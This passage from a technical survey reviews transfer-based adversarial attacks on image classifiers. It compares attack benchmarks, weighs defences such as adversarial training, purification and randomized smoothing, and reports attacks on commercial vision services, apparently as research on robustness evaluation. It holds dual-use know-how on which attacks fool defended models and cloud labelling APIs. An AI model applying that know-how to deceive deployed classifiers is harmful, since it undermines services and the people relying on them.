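In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 23 attacks against 11 defences. They sorted the attacks into five families and compared each attack with others in its family. They reduced each attack to its core idea, so DIM, for example, ran without momentum. They used 5,000 test images that four CNNs all classified correctly.

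DIM calculates one gradient per step by default, while SIM, Admix and variance tuning (the method behind VMI-FGSM) average several. In transfer from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, with 20 copies each, DIM succeeded on 76.46% of images and variance tuning, the newer method, on 68.62%. With one copy, DIM succeeded on 65.38%, so variance tuning seems better if DIM is tested only at its default setting.

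The main tests used a ResNet-50 surrogate and 50 steps with five copies each, or about 250 gradients per image. The success rates below are in per cent.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 |
| TIM, with real shifts | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 |
| Variance tuning | 95.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 |
| SIM | 93.8 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 |
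| Admix | 86.7 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 |

DIM, the oldest of the five attacks, leads on all four targets, though not against every defence. Its one-point lead over variance tuning on ViT may be due to chance, since the standard deviation for attacks with random elements reached 1.3 points in repeated runs on 1,000 images.

Zhao and colleagues attribute DIM's success to the variety of its copies. They measured how much each transformation changed the surrogate's highest logit and got 0.23 for DIM, 0.0017 for TIM, 0.00039 for SIM, 0.000091 for variance tuning and −0.035 for Admix. DIM has the highest value and transfers best, while Admix has the lowest and transfers worst. However, variance tuning changes the logit less than SIM does and still transfers better. The measure can also be negative, so increases and decreases may cancel out.

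The common benchmark agrees with these results on the older attacks once resizing gets several copies. DIM scores 49.6% there, below Admix (56.6%), but DEM, which averages several resized copies, scores 68.1%, ahead of SIM, Admix and VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues do not report how many copies DEM used. The benchmark's leaders are newer transformations such as L2T and OPS, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. A direct test against OPS would give DIM 26 copies per step for ten steps, to match OPS's default of 260 gradients.

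The two studies, and an older benchmark by Li and colleagues, hold different things fixed.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies per step | Equal for transformation attacks | Each attack's default | One when combining transformations |
| Steps (untargeted) | 10 or 50, by family | 10 | 100 |
| Momentum | Only if it is the attack's core idea | In most attacks | Tested in combinations |
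| Main budget | 16/255 | 16/255 | 8/255 |
| Main surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | Ten models in turn |

### Steps and budget

Zhao and colleagues also plotted success against the number of steps. The momentum attacks peaked within ten steps and sometimes got worse afterwards, and NI-FGSM had an advantage only at the beginning. The other iterative attacks, run without momentum, were still improving after ten steps, so the team ran them for 50. Testing every attack with the same number of steps can therefore stop some too early or run others past their peak. The common benchmark reduces this problem by adding momentum to most attacks.

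FIA's results depend heavily on the protocol. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it beats MI-FGSM on Inception-v3 by only 3 points in the common benchmark, but by 33 points (88.4% compared with 55.8%) in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. On ViT, it does slightly worse than MI-FGSM in the benchmark but nearly twice as well in their tests (61.8% compared with 31.4%). Because both studies use the same surrogate architecture, the difference probably comes from the number of steps, the chosen layer or the model's weights. FIA's poor transfer to transformers in the benchmark may therefore be due more to its settings than to the features it attacks.

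Changing the perturbation budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. At 16/255, CDA, which trains a generator to produce a perturbation in a single pass, did better than DIM on all four undefended targets, averaging 94.6% to DIM's 76.2%. At 8/255, DIM did better on all four, averaging 62.8% to CDA's 41.3%. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because CDA used a ResNet-152 surrogate and DIM used a ResNet-50, but each attack used the same surrogate at both budgets.

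### Gains over a stronger baseline

Researchers often test a new attack A by adding it to an old attack B and comparing the combination with B alone. The Admix paper, for example, compared Admix plus SIM with SIM alone. If A also adds extra copies of the image, the comparison may show only that more gradients help. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the same study, point out that such a comparison doesn't show whether A is better than B. By their count, only ten of the 23 original papers directly compared the new attack with another from the same family.

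Li and colleagues examined both problems in 2023 with TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 attacks. They used each of ten models as surrogate and as target. They reported the targets' accuracy on adversarial images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

When computation was matched by using the same number of noisy copies, a plain average of their gradients gave a stronger attack than variance tuning. Simple baselines also beat two other methods, IR and TAIG, when the baselines used the same transformations and as many gradients. Averaging seems to matter more than the specific ideas these attacks are named after.

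Li and colleagues then searched for the best combination of transformations and optimizers, using one copy per step. The strongest combination they found added random noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used momentum with a look-ahead. Averaged over the ten surrogates, it lowered the targets' accuracy to 42.4%, compared with 91.6% for I-FGSM. Replacing the look-ahead with ordinary momentum changed the result by only 0.04 points. Adding SIM or Admix weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 43.1% and 44.1% respectively.

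This combination gave other methods a much stronger baseline to improve on. The table shows the targets' average accuracy (%) against attacks generated on ResNet-50. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate.

| Added method | With I-FGSM | With the combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 35.7 |
| FIA | 68.5 | 38.2 |
| NAA | 70.3 | 38.0 |
| SGM | 72.6 | 32.0 |
| LGV | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| MBA | 63.4 | 27.1 |
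| RFA | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| DRA | 48.6 | 51.1 |

SGM, LGV and MBA still help the combined attack, though much less than they help I-FGSM. FIA and NAA lower accuracy by more than 17 points with I-FGSM but raise it slightly with the combined attack. RFA and DRA are the most useful additions to I-FGSM and the most harmful to the combined attack. This fits Jiang and Chen's finding that image transformations can hurt attacks from adversarially trained surrogates. DRA's retrained surrogate may have the same weakness. So DRA's high score in the common benchmark, where it runs with MI-FGSM, does not show that it would combine well with other methods.

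Zhao and colleagues found that adding DIM or momentum left the ranking within each family largely unchanged. This is compatible with the TA-Bench results, because Zhao and colleagues added only one method at a time, and a ranking can stay the same even if every gain shrinks.

Li and colleagues tuned each method on images separate from the test images, but against the same ten models that served as targets. An attacker without queries could not tune against the targets. To check the results, they tested the attacks on 15 other targets and reached mostly the same conclusions, although a different attack ranked first.

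### Weights, settings and saved files

Two papers that use "ResNet-50" may be using different models. Wang and colleagues note that recent weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. They recommend using these newer weights but do not measure how the change affects attack results.

TA-Bench shows that a surrogate's training can greatly affect an attack's results. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but differ in their training. Li and colleagues added SE, a method that turns one transformer into several classifiers, to their combined attack. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, this lowered the targets' accuracy from 36.6% to 18.6%, but with ViT-B it raised accuracy from 32.7% to 35.9%. A paper that tested only one of these two surrogates could therefore not show whether SE helps in general.

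Giving every attack the same settings can also be unfair. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) compared older attacks, including CW, whose parameter κ sets how far the wrong label's score must exceed the correct label's. The researchers set κ to 0 because the other attacks had no such parameter, but they acknowledged that a larger value might suit an attacker better. With κ = 0, CW can stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so the results don't show how well it performs at its best setting.

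The file format also matters, because saving an image rounds its pixel values. Wang and colleagues recommend saving images as PNG or JPG before testing them, again without measuring the effect. PNG adds no further loss, so correct rounding moves each value by at most half a level, about 3% of a 16-level budget. JPG compression discards fine detail and can change pixels by much more, possibly beyond the budget. It probably favours smooth perturbations, so results from the two formats are not interchangeable.

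### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

Because the max norm ignores how many pixels reach the limit, Zhao and colleagues also compared attacks on five measures of image quality. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), depends on the mean squared change:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

PGD, an attack almost identical to I-FGSM, has a PSNR of 28.1, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 10 levels. MI-FGSM has a PSNR of 24.9, which corresponds to 14.6 levels, so its mean squared change is about twice as large.

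The table converts PSNR into levels in this way and adds three measures. SSIM compares the structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. LPIPS compares their features in AlexNet, an early CNN. FID compares the distribution of Inception-v3 features in two sets of images. Lower values of LPIPS and FID mean greater similarity. All the attacks had a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Typical change (levels) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Success on Inception-v3 (%) |
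|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 | 43.6 |
| DIM | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.6 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 47.6 | 55.8 |
| FIA | 12.0 | 0.647 | 0.225 | 139.5 | 88.4 |
| RFA | 15.1 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 60.3 | 81.1 |
| CDA | 15.7 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 | 97.8 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks that transfer better tend to be more visible. DIM is an important exception because it transfers far better than PGD, yet the two are almost equal on every measure of visibility except FID. FID is a questionable measure here because it uses features from Inception-v3, which many of these attacks fool, so a high value may partly reflect successful transfer rather than visible change. The measures can also disagree. RFA changes pixels by about 15 levels but has the best SSIM, probably because its smooth perturbations preserve the structure of the image.

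The team also asked ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples to compare 3,000 pairs of altered images and choose the better-looking one or call them similar. The students rated attacks that use generators as the most visible. The pairs came from only ten photographs, and the students did not compare altered images with the originals, so the study ranks the attacks without showing whether an ordinary viewer would notice any of them.

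Perturbations can also be easy for software to recognize. A ResNet-18 trained on 400 images from each of 24 attacks was 60.43% accurate at identifying which attack had produced a new image, compared with about 4% by chance. CDA was especially easy to recognize because models labelled nearly all its images "harp". A defender would need examples of each attack to train such a detector.

### What to check in a claimed improvement

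- **Computation:** Did the older attacks get as many gradient evaluations per image as the new one?
- **Steps:** Did the researchers plot success against the number of steps, or did they stop every attack at ten?
- **Baseline:** Does the gain remain when the new method joins a strong combination of existing ones?
- **Models:** Did the tests include several surrogates and targets from different families, with the exact weights named? (TransferBench found that similarity between surrogate and target accounts for much of the reported success of ensembles.)
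- **Tuning:** Did the researchers choose the settings without using the target models?
- **Images:** Did they save the images to files, and did they compare visibility as well as the pixel budget?

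## Robust and defended targets

Most of the targets in the previous sections had no protection against adversarial examples. A defender can train the classifier to resist them, clean each image before classifying it, or classify many noisy copies of it and take the most common label. These defences usually work well against attacks that use an ordinary surrogate and small perturbations, but the strongest recent attacks defeat several of them with perturbations of up to 16/255.

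### How adversarial training reduces transfer

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. If the loss is roughly linear around the image, the inner maximum is about

$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1,$$

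so the training penalizes large input gradients as well as mistakes on clean images.

A robust model's gradient also points in a different direction from a standard model's, because the standard model relies partly on fragile features that the robust model has to give up. In the approximation by Demontis and colleagues, a transfer attack raises the target's loss by ε‖∇ℓ‖cos θ, where ‖∇ℓ‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the gradients of surrogate and target. Suppose a standard target has a gradient of length 3 and an alignment (cos θ) of 0.2 with a standard surrogate, so its loss rises by 0.6ε. If a robust target has a gradient of length 1 and an alignment of 0.05, its loss rises by 0.05ε, a twelfth as much. An attacker can improve the alignment by choosing a more suitable surrogate, but the target's smaller gradient still limits the attack.

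Many of the "adversarially trained" targets in early transfer papers were trained with a weaker method, ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples from other, fixed models to the training set. These examples are usually made with a single gradient step. The model learns to resist them but is never trained on the worst perturbations for its own weights. MI-FGSM rarely fooled models trained this way, but variance tuning later more than doubled its success rate on one of them. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports a success rate of about 60% for TIM and DIM combined against defended models.

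Weak training can also hide a model's gradient without making the model robust, a problem called gradient masking. This doesn't hinder a transfer attack, which takes its gradients from a surrogate. Djilani and colleagues report that Papernot and colleagues found gradient masking in models trained on very small perturbations, and got past the defence by doubling the budget of their surrogate attack. Training on larger perturbations gave real protection.

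### Established attacks against robust models

Djilani and colleagues argue that transfer attacks look strong because researchers test them with large perturbation budgets on weak targets. They used a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the usual one, and 5,000 ImageNet images. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's prediction, so mistakes on clean images did not inflate the results. Nine of the 13 attacks in their first experiment were transfer attacks, and the other four queried the target.

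The paper's headline result is that LGV's success rate falls from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence from 2020. That comparison changes both the architecture and the training, since the first target is a standard ResNet-50 and the second is a robust ResNet-18. When both targets are ResNet-50s, the rate falls from 90.11% to 1.33%. The paper elsewhere gives 2.92% for the robust ResNet-50, but the drop is more than 87 percentage points with either figure.

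The table shows percentage success rates against the standard and robust ResNet-50 models. The surrogate was a standard WideResNet-50-2, a wider version of the same architecture.

| Attack | Standard, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8 | 1.5 | 88.8 | 10.5 |
| DIM | 71.3 | 1.9 | 94.6 | 12.1 |
| TIM | 43.6 | 2.3 | 83.5 | 15.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.8 | 1.7 | 94.8 | 12.7 |
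| Ghost networks | 64.5 | 1.7 | 94.4 | 11.3 |
| LGV | 90.1 | 1.3 | 99.7 | 15.2 |

Even with a perturbation budget of 16/255, none of these attacks fools the robust model on more than 16% of images. Running five times as many steps raises MI-FGSM's success rate only to 12.7% and LGV's to 16.4%. TIM is the weakest of the six against the standard model but the strongest against the robust one at both budgets. Robust models may respond more to broad patterns than to fine detail, which would favour TIM's smoothed perturbations.

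Many images have perturbations that fool the robust ResNet-50, but attacks on an ordinary surrogate rarely find them. AutoAttack, a standard test suite with full access to the model, succeeds on 43.8% of images at 4/255. Square, which changes random square patches and checks the target's scores after each change, succeeds on 16.1%, and the most successful transfer attack succeeds on 2.9%.

Djilani and colleagues then tested nine robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Four of them combine adversarial training with large-scale pretraining, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging. No transfer attack fooled any of these on more than 1.2% of images at 4/255. Making a model larger without changing its training lowered AutoAttack's success but had no consistent effect on the success of transfer attacks.

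One highly ranked model, which combines a robust classifier with a standard one to improve accuracy on clean images, was an exception. AutoAttack fooled it on 25.5% of images, the lowest rate of the nine models and half the rate for the robust ResNet-18. But MI-FGSM fooled it more often than the ResNet-18, on 2.0% of images compared with 1.3%. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the standard component makes the combination vulnerable to attacks from ordinary surrogates. A model's leaderboard rank is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to how well it resists transfer.

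### Robust surrogates

If poor alignment accounts for much of the protection, an attacker should do better with a robust surrogate. Djilani and colleagues compared a standard WideResNet-101-2 with a robust one as surrogates, at a budget of 4/255. Each cell of the table gives the success rate (%) with the standard surrogate, followed by the rate with the robust one.

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust Swin-L |
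|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6 → 16.0 | 1.0 → 12.4 | 0.5 → 8.9 |
| DIM | 66.0 → 15.3 | 1.5 → 13.8 | 0.9 → 8.7 |
| Ghost networks | 49.4 → 18.0 | 1.1 → 14.2 | 0.5 → 8.2 |
| LGV | 87.4 → 81.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 1.1 → 1.6 |

The robust surrogate makes most attacks far more successful against robust targets and far less successful against the standard one. Gradient measurements on 1,000 images support the explanation, since the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones, even when the architectures were very different. In the earlier numerical example, raising the alignment from 0.05 to 0.3 would make the attack six times as effective, but still half as effective as the attack on the standard target.

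LGV gained little because its extra training at a high learning rate destroyed the surrogate's robustness. When Djilani and colleagues directly attacked ten of the versions this training produced, all ten had 0% accuracy on the attacked images, while ten ghost networks made from the same surrogate averaged 51.5%. LGV had in effect turned a robust surrogate into a standard one, which is also why it still did well against the standard ResNet-50.

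The query-based ensemble attack BASES had the highest success rate against Swin-L, at 12.6%. The team that trained the target also trained one of the attack's surrogates, a robust Swin-B, with the same kind of recipe, so an unusually close match between the two models may explain part of this result.

Other experiments found that adversarially trained surrogates help against ordinary targets too. The surrogates' degree of robustness probably explains much of the disagreement. Djilani and colleagues used very robust surrogates and acknowledge that they did not study mildly robust ones, which keep more of the fragile features that ordinary models use. The small budget of 4/255 may also matter, since a very robust surrogate resists most perturbations of that size. In a one-shot attack, the attacker has to guess how robust the target is before choosing a surrogate.

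### Clean errors in the common benchmark

The common benchmark tests attacks that RobustBlack leaves out, such as MEF, OPS and DRA. But its success rates on defended models are easy to misread because they include mistakes the models would have made without an attack, and Wang and colleagues do not report those models' error rates on clean images.

A model's lowest error rate under any attack is a rough upper bound on its clean error rate, because attacks seldom correct a model's mistakes. The second column of the table gives the lowest error rate among the benchmark's untargeted attacks, and the other columns give the published success rates, all in per cent.

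| Defence | Lowest | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | MEF | OPS | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 38.4 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 47.6 | 60.9 | 70.8 |
| RS | 26.2 | 26.2 | 27.4 | 41.2 | 69.4 | 85.7 |
| HGD | 1.4 | 5.9 | 17.9 | 86.7 | 98.1 | 93.2 |
| NRP | 15.3 | 42.3 | 58.5 | 81.6 | 92.5 | 86.4 |
| DiffPure | 8.4 | 8.7 | 13.3 | 44.3 | 88.9 | 75.3 |

Many weak attacks score just under 40% on the adversarially trained model, AT, as one would expect if they add almost nothing to a clean error of about 38%. If so, I-FGSM causes only 1.3 points of the 39.7% and MI-FGSM 2.2 points. Dividing by the 61.6% of images that the model would otherwise classify correctly gives an estimate of how often each attack really works:

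- I-FGSM: 2%
- MI-FGSM: 4%
- MEF: 15%
- OPS: 37%
- DRA: 53%

If the true clean error is below 38.4%, all of these estimates are too low. The same correction gives 10% for LGV, compared with 15% against RobustBlack's robust ResNet-50 at the same budget, so the two studies roughly agree on the older attacks.

OPS and DRA do much better than any of the pure transfer attacks in RobustBlack's tests, so RobustBlack's finding that simple adversarial training stops most advanced attacks does not extend to these two at 16/255. Neither study shows whether OPS and DRA would also succeed at 4/255 or against the newest robust models. The benchmark's AT model dates from 2020 and seems to be inaccurate even on clean images.

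DRA does better than OPS against AT and RS but worse against the three defences that clean the image. This fits how the attacks work. DRA retrains the surrogate, which may bring its gradients closer to those of models trained in unusual ways. OPS averages gradients over many noisy and transformed copies of the image, which may help the attack still work after a defence alters the image.

### Purification

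Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation first. HGD, the high-level representation guided denoiser, does this with a trained network D. A denoiser that only tries to restore the pixels leaves small errors, and the classifier's layers can amplify them. HGD therefore compares the classifier's features or scores for the cleaned image with those for the original. In outline, it minimizes

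$$\|f_k(D(x^{adv})) - f_k(x)\|_1,$$

where f_k is the classifier's output at a late layer k.

Against HGD, I-FGSM succeeds on only 5.9% of images, MI-FGSM on 17.9%, DIM on 42.0% and MEF on 86.7%. OPS reaches 98.1%, about the same as its 98.7% on the undefended Inception-v3. A denoiser such as HGD learns from examples of particular attacks, so it may not remove the perturbations that a later attack produces. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that some defences overfit to the attacks their designers used to develop them.

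NRP also uses a trained network to remove perturbations, but its results are harder to interpret. I-FGSM succeeds on 42.3% of images with NRP in place, more often than on any of the benchmark's undefended targets. Clean errors cannot explain most of that 42.3%, because the lowest attack success rate against NRP is 15.3%. The benchmark does not report how often the same attacks fool the classifier without NRP, so the results do not show how much protection NRP provides.

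DiffPure relies on a diffusion model instead of learning to undo specific attacks. It first mixes the image with random noise z,

$$x_a = \sqrt{a}\,x^{adv} + \sqrt{1-a}\,z,$$

and then removes the noise in small steps. The number a, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the image remains. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases the object along with it.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a = 0.9. A perturbation of 16/255 is then 0.125 on this scale and shrinks to 0.119 in the mixture, while the noise has a typical size of 0.316. At a single pixel, the noise is typically larger than the perturbation. Averaged over a 10-by-10 block, however, the noise shrinks to about 0.032, while a perturbation that shifts the whole block in the same direction stays at 0.119. The diffusion model can easily wrongly treat such a broad shift as part of the picture and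 keep it.

This fits the success of smoothing methods such as TIM against DiffPure. OPS searches for perturbations that survive noise and many other changes, though it does not smooth its gradients with a fixed kernel. It succeeds on 88.9% of images, compared with 8.7% for I-FGSM.

Zhao and colleagues also found that transfer attacks largely bypass DiffPure, and concluded that its strong results in white-box tests give a false sense of security. An attacker with full access could submit the same images as a transfer attacker, so if transfer attacks do better at the same perturbation budget, the white-box tests missed a stronger attack. This could happen because DiffPure's repeated random steps make its gradient hard to calculate, and transfer attacks don't need that gradient. The size of the gap is only meaningful if both tests use the same budget, though, and Zhao and colleagues mostly used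 16/255.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the winning label to a share p > ½ of all possible noisy copies, no perturbation with a straight-line length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In practice, the defender estimates p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

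With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that changes each of the 150,528 values in a benchmark image by 16/255 has a length of 24.3, and one that changes each by 4/255 has a length of 6.1. Both lengths exceed R, so the success of the attacks in the benchmark doesn't contradict the guarantee.

Outside the guaranteed range, smoothing still blocks the older attacks. MI-FGSM has a 27.4% success rate against RS, barely above the lowest figure of 26.2%. After the same correction for clean errors, OPS succeeds on about 59% of the remaining images and DRA on about 81%. OPS may benefit from adding noise to its copies at every step, because the resulting average gradient resembles that of a smoothed classifier.

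Targeted attacks are much weaker against AT, RS, NRP and DiffPure. None produces the chosen label on more than 3.5% of images, except for SVRE against NRP (18.1%) and OPS, whose figures are doubtful.

### Training against public models

Adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who knows its weights, but usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. PubDef defends against a narrower threat, an attacker who downloads public models and runs known transfer attacks on them. It trains the target on adversarial examples from several public models. This follows the basic idea of the earlier ensemble adversarial training, but PubDef chooses the surrogates more carefully.

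PubDef treats this choice as a game in which the attacker picks a surrogate and an attack method, and the defender decides which combinations to prepare for. Suppose there are only two surrogates, one standard and one robust. The table shows the target's percentage accuracy under attack from each.

| Defender trains against | Attacker uses the standard surrogate | Attacker uses the robust surrogate |
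|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate only | 80 | 40 |
| Robust surrogate only | 50 | 70 |

If the defender trains the target only on examples from the standard surrogate, an attacker who knows this can hold accuracy to 40%. With examples from only the robust surrogate, the figure is 50%. If accuracy varies in proportion to the training mix, taking a third of the examples from the standard surrogate and the rest from the robust one gives 60% against both, so the attacker gains nothing by switching surrogates. There are dozens of public models, and training against all of them would take too much computation, so the defender needs a small group whose examples also protect the target against attacks made with the others.

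In its own evaluation, PubDef resists attacks generated on public models, whether or not it was trained against those models, and keeps high accuracy on clean images. This is attractive for a company that keeps its weights secret, because ordinary customers rarely send adversarial images and the company would notice any large loss of accuracy.

PubDef's protection depends on the attacker behaving as expected. Someone who trains a private surrogate, or retrains a public one as DRA does, isn't using the models that the defender prepared for. OPS, an attack that appeared after PubDef, could also expose weaknesses that older attacks missed, as later attacks did with ensemble adversarial training. PubDef's training also doesn't address attackers who obtain the weights, and the defender needs other measures against attackers who send many queries.

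Protection against transfer attacks can conflict with protection against query attacks. Research presented at AAAI found that training with a lower learning rate, which means smaller changes to the weights at each step, makes models more resistant to transfer attacks but less resistant to query attacks. A plausible reason is that a higher rate produces a smoother model, which is harder to fool by searching around an image but may have gradients more like those of other models. A public image-recognition service faces both kinds of attack, so choosing the learning rate to stop only one could leave it more exposed to the other.

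## Commercial image-recognition services

Companies such as Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu sell access to image classifiers that run on their own computers. A customer uploads a picture and receives a list of labels, each with a confidence score. An attacker does not know the classifier's architecture, its training data or whether it includes a defence. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the services also process each picture before classifying it and do not disclose how. This processing may weaken the attacker's perturbation.

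The attacker also doesn't know which labels the service can return. When Papernot and colleagues attacked hosted digit classifiers in 2016, they had trained the classifiers themselves and knew the ten labels. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that Baidu's labelling service recognizes more than 100,000 categories. A surrogate trained on ImageNet has 1,000, and many of them have no exact counterpart at the service. The surrogate's "weapon" may correspond to the service's "gun" or "knife", and the service may return the label for "microphone" in Chinese.

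### Deciding what counts as success

In laboratory tests, an untargeted attack succeeds if the target model's single label is wrong. This rule doesn't suit commercial labelling services, which can return several correct labels for one picture. For example, Amazon's service labelled an unaltered picture of a baseball as "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three labels are reasonable, but the laboratory rule would count an error because the top label is not "baseball".

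Suppose the service returns "Sphere" (82%), "Fruit" (61%) and "Baseball" (41%) for an altered copy of an image, and the surrogate classifies the same copy as an orange. Whether the attack counts as a success depends on the rule used to score the service's labels.

| Rule for success | Result |
|---|---|
| The top label changes | Success |
| No baseball label scores above 50% | Success |
| No baseball label scores above 10% | Failure |
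| A label that fits "orange" scores above 50% | Success, if "Fruit" fits |

Mao and colleagues dealt with this by using a label mapping and a confidence threshold. For each surrogate label c, they sent clean images to the service and picked out by hand the returned labels that fit, which gave a set M_c. If P is the service's list of labels l with scores s, and σ is the threshold, then c matches the response when

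$$\exists\,(l,s)\in P:\quad s>\sigma \ \text{ and }\ l\in M_c.$$

An altered image is "misclassified" if its original label no longer matches, and "matched" if the surrogate's wrong label matches. An image can be either or both. With a threshold of 10%, the altered baseball in the example matches "orange" but is still correctly classified.

If the mapping leaves out an acceptable label, the misclassification rate will be too high and the matching rate too low. A mapping that is too broad has the opposite effect. The researchers' mapping for "baseball" included "Team Sport" and "Athlete", so a picture that the service took for a football match could still count as correctly classified.

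### The Clarifai test

In 2016, Liu and colleagues ran the first test of a transfer-based attack on a large-scale commercial classifier, sending altered ImageNet photographs to the labelling service Clarifai. They did not query it to build a surrogate. They judged by eye that Clarifai had labelled all 100 original photographs correctly, then submitted 400 altered copies, half of them made for targeted attacks.

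Of the targeted images, 100 were made on VGG-16 alone and 100 on an ensemble of four CNNs. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the original content for 57% of the VGG-16 images and 76% of the ensemble images. It returned labels close to the target label for 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images. Clarifai also misclassified most of the untargeted images.

Whether a label was "close" was again judged by eye. Clarifai returned "cherry", "branch" and "fruit" for a dog sled altered to look like a rose hip, and "sea seal" and "ocean" for a pug altered to look like a sea lion. These results show that an altered image can push a model with a different label set towards the chosen category, even if the model cannot return the exact label.

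The comparison between one model and four is less clear because the ensemble images also had more noise, with a root-mean-square change of about 31 levels, compared with 24 for the VGG-16 images.

### Four services and 180 settings

Mao and colleagues ran a much larger test on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They altered 200 images, 20 from each of ten ImageNet categories, in 180 different ways, which gave 36,000 images. The 180 settings combined nine attacks with different surrogates, most of which were ResNets of three depths, with or without pretraining, trained on ordinary, augmented or adversarial images. The perturbation budget was 0.1, or about 25/255, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the noise was visible.

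The table gives average rates, in per cent, over the 162 settings with ResNet surrogates. The last column comes from a separate experiment with random noise.

| Service | Threshold | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50 | 23.2 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 10 | 19.3 | 2.9 | 36.7 |
| AWS | 50 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Aliyun | 10 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 25.4 |

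The averages show the results an inexperienced attacker could expect from picking a setting at random. The researchers explicitly warn against using them to rank the services. The test covered only ten categories and relied on hand-made mappings. The thresholds also differ, because Google and AWS mostly return labels with high scores, while the other two attach low scores to many labels. A lower threshold keeps more labels, which makes the correct one harder to remove and a wrong one easier to add. This may be why Aliyun has the lowest misclassification rate but nearly the highest matching rate.

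The services ranked differently on a second task, classifying faces as male or female, which Google did not offer. Aliyun classified altered pictures of women as male more often than Baidu did (8.2% compared with 6.9%), but Baidu made the opposite mistake more often (11.7% compared with 4.9%).

The paper treats the positive matching rates as evidence that targeted attacks can work on real services. This evidence is weaker than the Clarifai result because the "target" was whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, usually not one chosen in advance, and there were only ten labels to choose from. The paper also compares the rates with zero, although some clean images might match a second category if the mappings are broad.

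### Why one-step attacks won

FGSM caused misclassification at a rate about seven percentage points higher than its iterative counterpart. Attacks that look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, such as CW and DeepFool, did about 12 points worse than FGSM. The researchers suggest that an attack transfers less well when it uses too much information about the surrogate, and they recommend testing a service with FGSM first.

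The random-noise experiment points to a simpler explanation, the size of the perturbation. Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by the full budget, redrawing the noise up to 1,000 times until the surrogate gave a wrong answer. This method beat the average attack on all four services without using gradients. Its misclassification rate on Google was 39.1%, while the paper's regression implies about 30% for FGSM. Across all the attacks, the perturbation's Euclidean length had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the misclassification rate.

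At 25 levels, much of the damage may come from the amount of noise rather than from weaknesses that the surrogate and the service share. Keeping only noise that fools the surrogate also favours images that are easy to misclassify. A control with unselected noise would show how much of each attack's success depends on the surrogate.

The choice of surrogate mattered less than the choice of attack. ResNet, VGG and Inception surrogates gave similar results. Depth had no consistent effect. VGG-16 did almost eight points better than both a shallower and a deeper VGG, while the three ResNets were about equal.

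Pretraining the surrogate lowered the misclassification rate by about two points and raised the matching rate by about two. Both rates should rise as the surrogate becomes more similar to the services, so they should have moved in the same direction. The researchers conclude that similarity between models is ill-defined, at least when measured by accuracy. An attacker therefore can't choose a surrogate for a service by accuracy alone.

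None of the nine attacks used momentum, input transformations, feature-level losses or an ensemble, so the averages are best read as a record of how well the services resisted simple attacks at the time. The advice to start with FGSM is also outdated, since MI-FGSM beats it on almost every target in the common benchmark.

### Newer attacks on Google Cloud Vision

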